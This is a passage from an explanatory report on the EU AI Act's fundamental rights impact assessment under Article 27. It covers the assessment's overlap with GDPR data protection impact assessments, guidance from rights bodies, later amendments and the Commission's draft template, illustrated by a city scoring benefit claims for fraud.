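Gill-Pedro argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for deployers, although the Act largely fixes providers' duties across the EU. If so, campaigners would have another way to recover what they lost. A member state could require its own public bodies to consult claimants or assess more systems, and a city could decide against using a system without breaching EU law on free trade. The argument concerns public authorities, so private employers would gain little from it.

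The Act's original wording, that the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA, did not specify how much of the DPIA deployers could reuse. According to the law firm Cooley, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that wording with effect from 27 July 2026. Where a DPIA already meets one of Article 27's requirements, the deployer may now refer to the relevant section of the DPIA in its FRIA or copy it in.

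ECNL had itself recommended cross-references, and it welcomed the decision to keep the FRIA. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with ECNL and others, accepts cross-references where the DPIA actually covers the same point, but raises the concern that deployers will declare that the DPIA covers everything and skip the FRIA. The new wording does not permit this, because the references go inside a FRIA that the deployer must still carry out. Detecting careless cross-references will depend on the market surveillance authorities.

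The campaigners were disappointed with the Act in 2024. On 3 April, the European Disability Forum, which had helped draft the 2022 amendments, published a statement headed "EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights". Gill-Pedro cites the statement's criticism that the FRIA does not require meaningful engagement with the people and groups concerned. The forum had particular reason to object because the 2022 amendments would have made users check a system against EU accessibility law and notify the representatives of any group at particular risk, and Article 27 requires neither.

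## Guidance on the assessment and the Commission's draft template, 2023 to 2026

Article 27 lists what a FRIA must contain but does not explain how a deployer should look for harms or decide which matter most. The Act leaves part of this to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, which must produce a questionnaire for deployers. Once the Act was law, campaigners and human rights institutions therefore turned to what the questionnaire should contain. ECNL could draw on its work from 2023, when it published indicators for impact assessments and, with the digital rights group Access Now, a paper on assessments under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

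### ENNHRI's requests to the Commission

ENNHRI sent the Commission ten recommendations in April 2025. It said that a DPIA cannot replace a FRIA, but supported this only by saying that the two differ in nature and purpose and by citing Article 27(4), in wording the EU has since replaced. It argued better about who should do the work and what they should ask first.

ENNHRI wants the template to require expertise in fundamental rights, whether one person or a team carries out the FRIA, so it objects to leaving the assessment to data protection officers alone. In the example of the city that scores benefit claims for fraud, the data protection officer can explain which records the system uses, but someone who knows social security law is more likely to see what a claimant loses during a long investigation. The EDPB's draft DPIA template has a field for the team's members and their roles, so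 a joint assessment could at least show whether such a person took part.

ENNHRI also wants deployers to ask whether they need AI. It borrows these "zero questions" from HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI systems. The city would ask whether scoring is the most suitable solution, whether it has considered non-automated alternatives, and what would happen if it did nothing. Before deciding, it would also budget for finding and correcting bias.

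A DPIA must assess necessity and proportionality, so it has the firmer legal basis on this point. Article 27 starts with a description of the process in which the deployer will use the system, which more or less presupposes the decision to use AI. A city that answered only what Article 27 lists could skip a question that its DPIA had covered, at least for personal data.

A DPIA assesses risks to data subjects, whereas the FRIA is broader because Article 27 also mentions "groups of persons". ENNHRI would also include harm to democracy and the environment, relying on the Act's recitals because Article 27 itself does not cover them. Its example of social media algorithms that polarise voters is a poor fit because Article 27 rarely applies to private platforms. A better example would be a fraud detection system that makes people in a whole district afraid to claim benefits.

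ENNHRI calls consultation with affected people essential and cites recital 96 of the Act. The wording in the European Commission's *Recital 96* is weaker. Deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, so the city may consult claimants but does not have to. ENNHRI's request for public registers of FRIA findings is more closely connected to the article, which requires deployers to describe their complaint mechanisms. Claimants will struggle to use these mechanisms if they do not know what the system does.

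### The guide from ECNL and the Danish Institute

On 12 December 2025, ECNL published *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), developed with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, to give deployers more practical help. It divides the assessment into five phases and includes a questionnaire template, to which AlgorithmWatch and Michele Loi contributed extensively. The guide is mainly for public authorities, but other organisations can use it. Iris Muis, who co-wrote the Dutch government's FRAIA, was among its advisers.

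ECNL is most concerned that deployers will reduce the FRIA to a checklist. It says an assessment "must inform deployment decisions, not merely justify them after the fact". Article 27 does not clearly require this, since the final Act dropped the explicit duty not to deploy a system with unmanaged risks. A public body that follows the guide therefore accepts some limits voluntarily.

To make that decision, a deployer needs a way to compare harms, such as the ranking by severity that ENNHRI favours. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises EU-funded researchers on method, with a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the Commission's method for these researchers has four levels of likelihood and four of severity for each right, with no numerical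 scores and no averaging across rights.

The ban on averaging matters for the argument about separate assessments. If the city protected its files very well but often stopped payments wrongly, an average could make the overall risk look moderate and hide the harm to the right to social security. An organisation could also judge each right separately within a DPIA, but the GDPR's minimum contents for a DPIA do not require it.

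FRA interviewed providers, deployers and experts for *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) and found that many of them did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. It published the report in December 2025, more than a year after the AI Act entered into force and five years after its earlier interview study. The finding is a stronger argument for clear instructions than for a second legal duty, because an organisation that does not know how to look for discrimination will probably do it badly in either assessment.

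### How much of a DPIA a deployer can reuse

Pandit and Rintamäki (2024), of Dublin City University, examined the overlap more closely in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*. Citing earlier work with colleagues, they report that the Act's list of high-risk uses contains 25 separate conditions. A DPIA is necessary under 22 of them and may be necessary under the other three, depending on the circumstances.

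This supports the complaint about duplication, because it suggests that few deployers will ever do a FRIA without a DPIA. It also makes the AWO opinion's examples without personal data look less typical, at least among the listed uses. But the figure counts legal categories, not AI systems or organisations. It shows how often both duties are likely to arise, but not how much of a finished DPIA can be reused in a FRIA.

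For that, Pandit and Rintamäki compared the contents of the assessments in four areas. They give no percentages.

| Area | What the assessments share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Purposes, data, people concerned, scale, location, any profiling or scoring | The DPIA adds the legal basis for processing; the FRIA adds non-personal data, the system's development, its user interface and planned changes |
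| Necessity and proportionality | Whether the means suit the purpose | The GDPR asks about processing personal data; the AI Act does not directly use the terms, so Pandit and Rintamäki infer them |
| Risks to rights | The likelihood and severity of harm | The DPIA covers all rights and freedoms, including those in the GDPR; the FRIA covers fundamental rights only |
| Measures | Technical and organisational safeguards | The GDPR concentrates on keeping data confidential, intact and available; the AI Act adds human oversight, accuracy, robustness and complaints |

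The comparison probably overstates the overlap in descriptions. Article 27 is vague, so Pandit and Rintamäki filled it in from other articles, many of which bind providers. They then organised the result using their own list of DPIA contents, so some of the similarity comes from their method. They leave a detailed comparison for later work.

Their third row also reverses the campaigners' argument. Pandit and Rintamäki treat the DPIA as the wider assessment because they read "rights and freedoms" in the GDPR as all-encompassing. That reading is respectable, but the guidance and interviews from before the AI Act suggest that few organisations applied it in their DPIAs. Many deployers may therefore have no DPIA section on discrimination to copy into their FRIA.

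### The city's benefit scoring as an illustration

Pandit and Rintamäki divide a FRIA into five stages, which the city from the earlier example could follow. The details here are invented.

The city first checks whether it needs a FRIA. It assumes it does, because it is a public body and the system affects people's access to benefits. This would be a good time to ask ENNHRI's zero questions, which have no stage of their own in the scheme. If a trial of random checks had found nearly as much overpayment as the scoring, the city could stop here.

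Otherwise, it incorporates its DPIA, whose descriptions of the claim data, the purpose of the scores and the staff who see them need little rewriting.

The third stage is gathering the missing information. The city compares its plans with the provider's intended purpose and finds that they conflict. The provider sold the system for choosing which claims to check, but the welfare department hopes to suspend payments whenever the score is high. The team also lists people who may not appear in the data, such as those who give up applying, and asks whether the city can change the threshold or switch the system off without the provider's help. It then identifies risks and safeguards, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

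Pandit and Rintamäki's list of risks could mislead the team at this point because it covers only failures and abuse: breakdowns, faulty components, reduced efficiency, wrong outputs, unauthorised use, attacks and hacking. If officers used to investigate single mothers more than other claimants, a system trained on their records could work as intended and continue the pattern. Pandit and Rintamäki mention bias elsewhere, so a careful team should catch this, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's instruction to imagine harm from software that works as designed is a better safeguard.

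In the fourth stage, the team identifies which rights each consequence affects. A stopped payment affects the right to social security, and extra checks on single mothers affect the right to equal treatment. The team also records the type of each impact, such as whether it limits a right or prevents people from exercising it, because the remedy depends on the type. If an investigation would leave claimants without money, for example, the city could keep paying them until the investigation ends.

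Finally, the city notifies the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval. ECNL's condition that the assessment should inform the decision therefore depends on the welfare director reading the assessment before the city starts using the system.

### A later start date

Deployers were due to start carrying out fundamental rights impact assessments on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027. The legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and establishing national authorities, and argued that keeping the original date would raise costs too much.

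The same regulation introduced the option of cross-referencing a DPIA, and the AI Office's template must offer this option where relevant. The recitals do not explain the change, so it is unclear how much saving the legislators expected or what evidence they had of duplicated work.

Another amendment, Article 4a, may do more for the quality of assessments. It allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The municipal official in FRA's 2020 interviews who could not get the data for a fairness check might now have a legal basis, though the article creates no duty to test for bias. Relying on the article would also bring more sensitive data into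 the project, which the DPIA would then have to cover, so the fundamental rights assessment and the DPIA would depend on each other.

The regulation also affects who can examine a FRIA. According to ENNHRI, at least 15 member states had by April 2025 named their national human rights institutions among the bodies with special powers to obtain documents about high-risk systems. Under the European Union's amendments, these bodies send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which in most cases will already have the deployer's results. An institution that doubts the city's assessment could therefore get the results without relying on the city.

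Some systems may be exempt for longer. A recital confirms that if a provider lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the rules apply, further units can enter service without additional obligations as long as the design is unchanged. A bank that adopts an older credit scoring product in 2028 might therefore not need a FRIA. The Act sets a separate final deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

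Article 27(2) also lets a deployer rely, "in similar cases", on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's existing impact assessment. This could weaken local assessment more than borrowing from a DPIA does, because a provider's assessment may describe a typical customer, while the city's DPIA at least concerns the city's own claimants. The effect will depend largely on how strictly authorities interpret "similar".

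### The Commission's draft

The European Commission published the draft template on 16 November 2026, more than three months after the duty's original start date. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invited comments until 15 January 2027. The AI Office developed the template with input from FRA. A draft explanatory notice covers, among other things, which deployers must do a FRIA and when, and how their duty relates to the provider's.

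This at least partly meets two of ENNHRI's requests: a public consultation, and guidance alongside the form, including on which private companies count as providers of public services. ENNHRI had also wanted early involvement, but the public consultation began only once there was a complete draft.

Deployers will have to use the AI Office's template once it is final, whereas the EDPB's DPIA form is voluntary. The template matters more because the Act sets few other requirements for the FRIA. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with little procedure beyond submitting the template. A busy deployer has little reason to raise an issue that the template does not cover.

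The European Commission says its draft follows the structure of Article 27(1). That article has no separate point on whether the deployer needs AI, or on consultation. The AI Office could add questions on both under the existing points, but a deployer could still lawfully answer that it had consulted nobody, because recital 96 leaves it to the deployer whether to consult. ECNL's condition that the assessment must inform the decision to deploy also has no obvious place in this structure.

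The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the draft on one of their own systems. If too many volunteered, it planned to choose a balanced mix of uses, organisations and countries. The tests should reveal confusing questions and show how long the form takes to complete, providing badly needed figures for the argument about duplication. They are less likely to reveal harms that deployers overlook, unless someone independent examines the same systems.

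The Commission will later turn the template into an automated tool on its AI Act information platform. Pandit and Rintamäki pointed out that such a tool could range from a simple form to software that infers the effects on rights by itself. The more the tool infers, the greater the risk of the box-ticking that ECNL fears. Deployers already have at least one alternative, a free desktop program from the Catalan data protection authority. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that the program rates four risk indicators for each affected right.

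Banks must do FRIAs when they use AI to score borrowers. In its June 2026 response to the consultation on the EDPB's draft DPIA template, the European Banking Federation (EBF) argued that organisations should not have to complete every field for every DPIA. It wanted them to be able to refer to existing documents instead, including FRIAs, as long as readers could trace the references.

This is a reasonable request from organisations that already have working procedures, and it does not challenge the FRIA itself. Together with the amended Article 27, however, it would mean that a bank's DPIA could refer to its FRIA for discrimination while the FRIA referred back to the DPIA, with the analysis in neither. EBF's traceability condition would make the gap easy to find if the authority followed the references.
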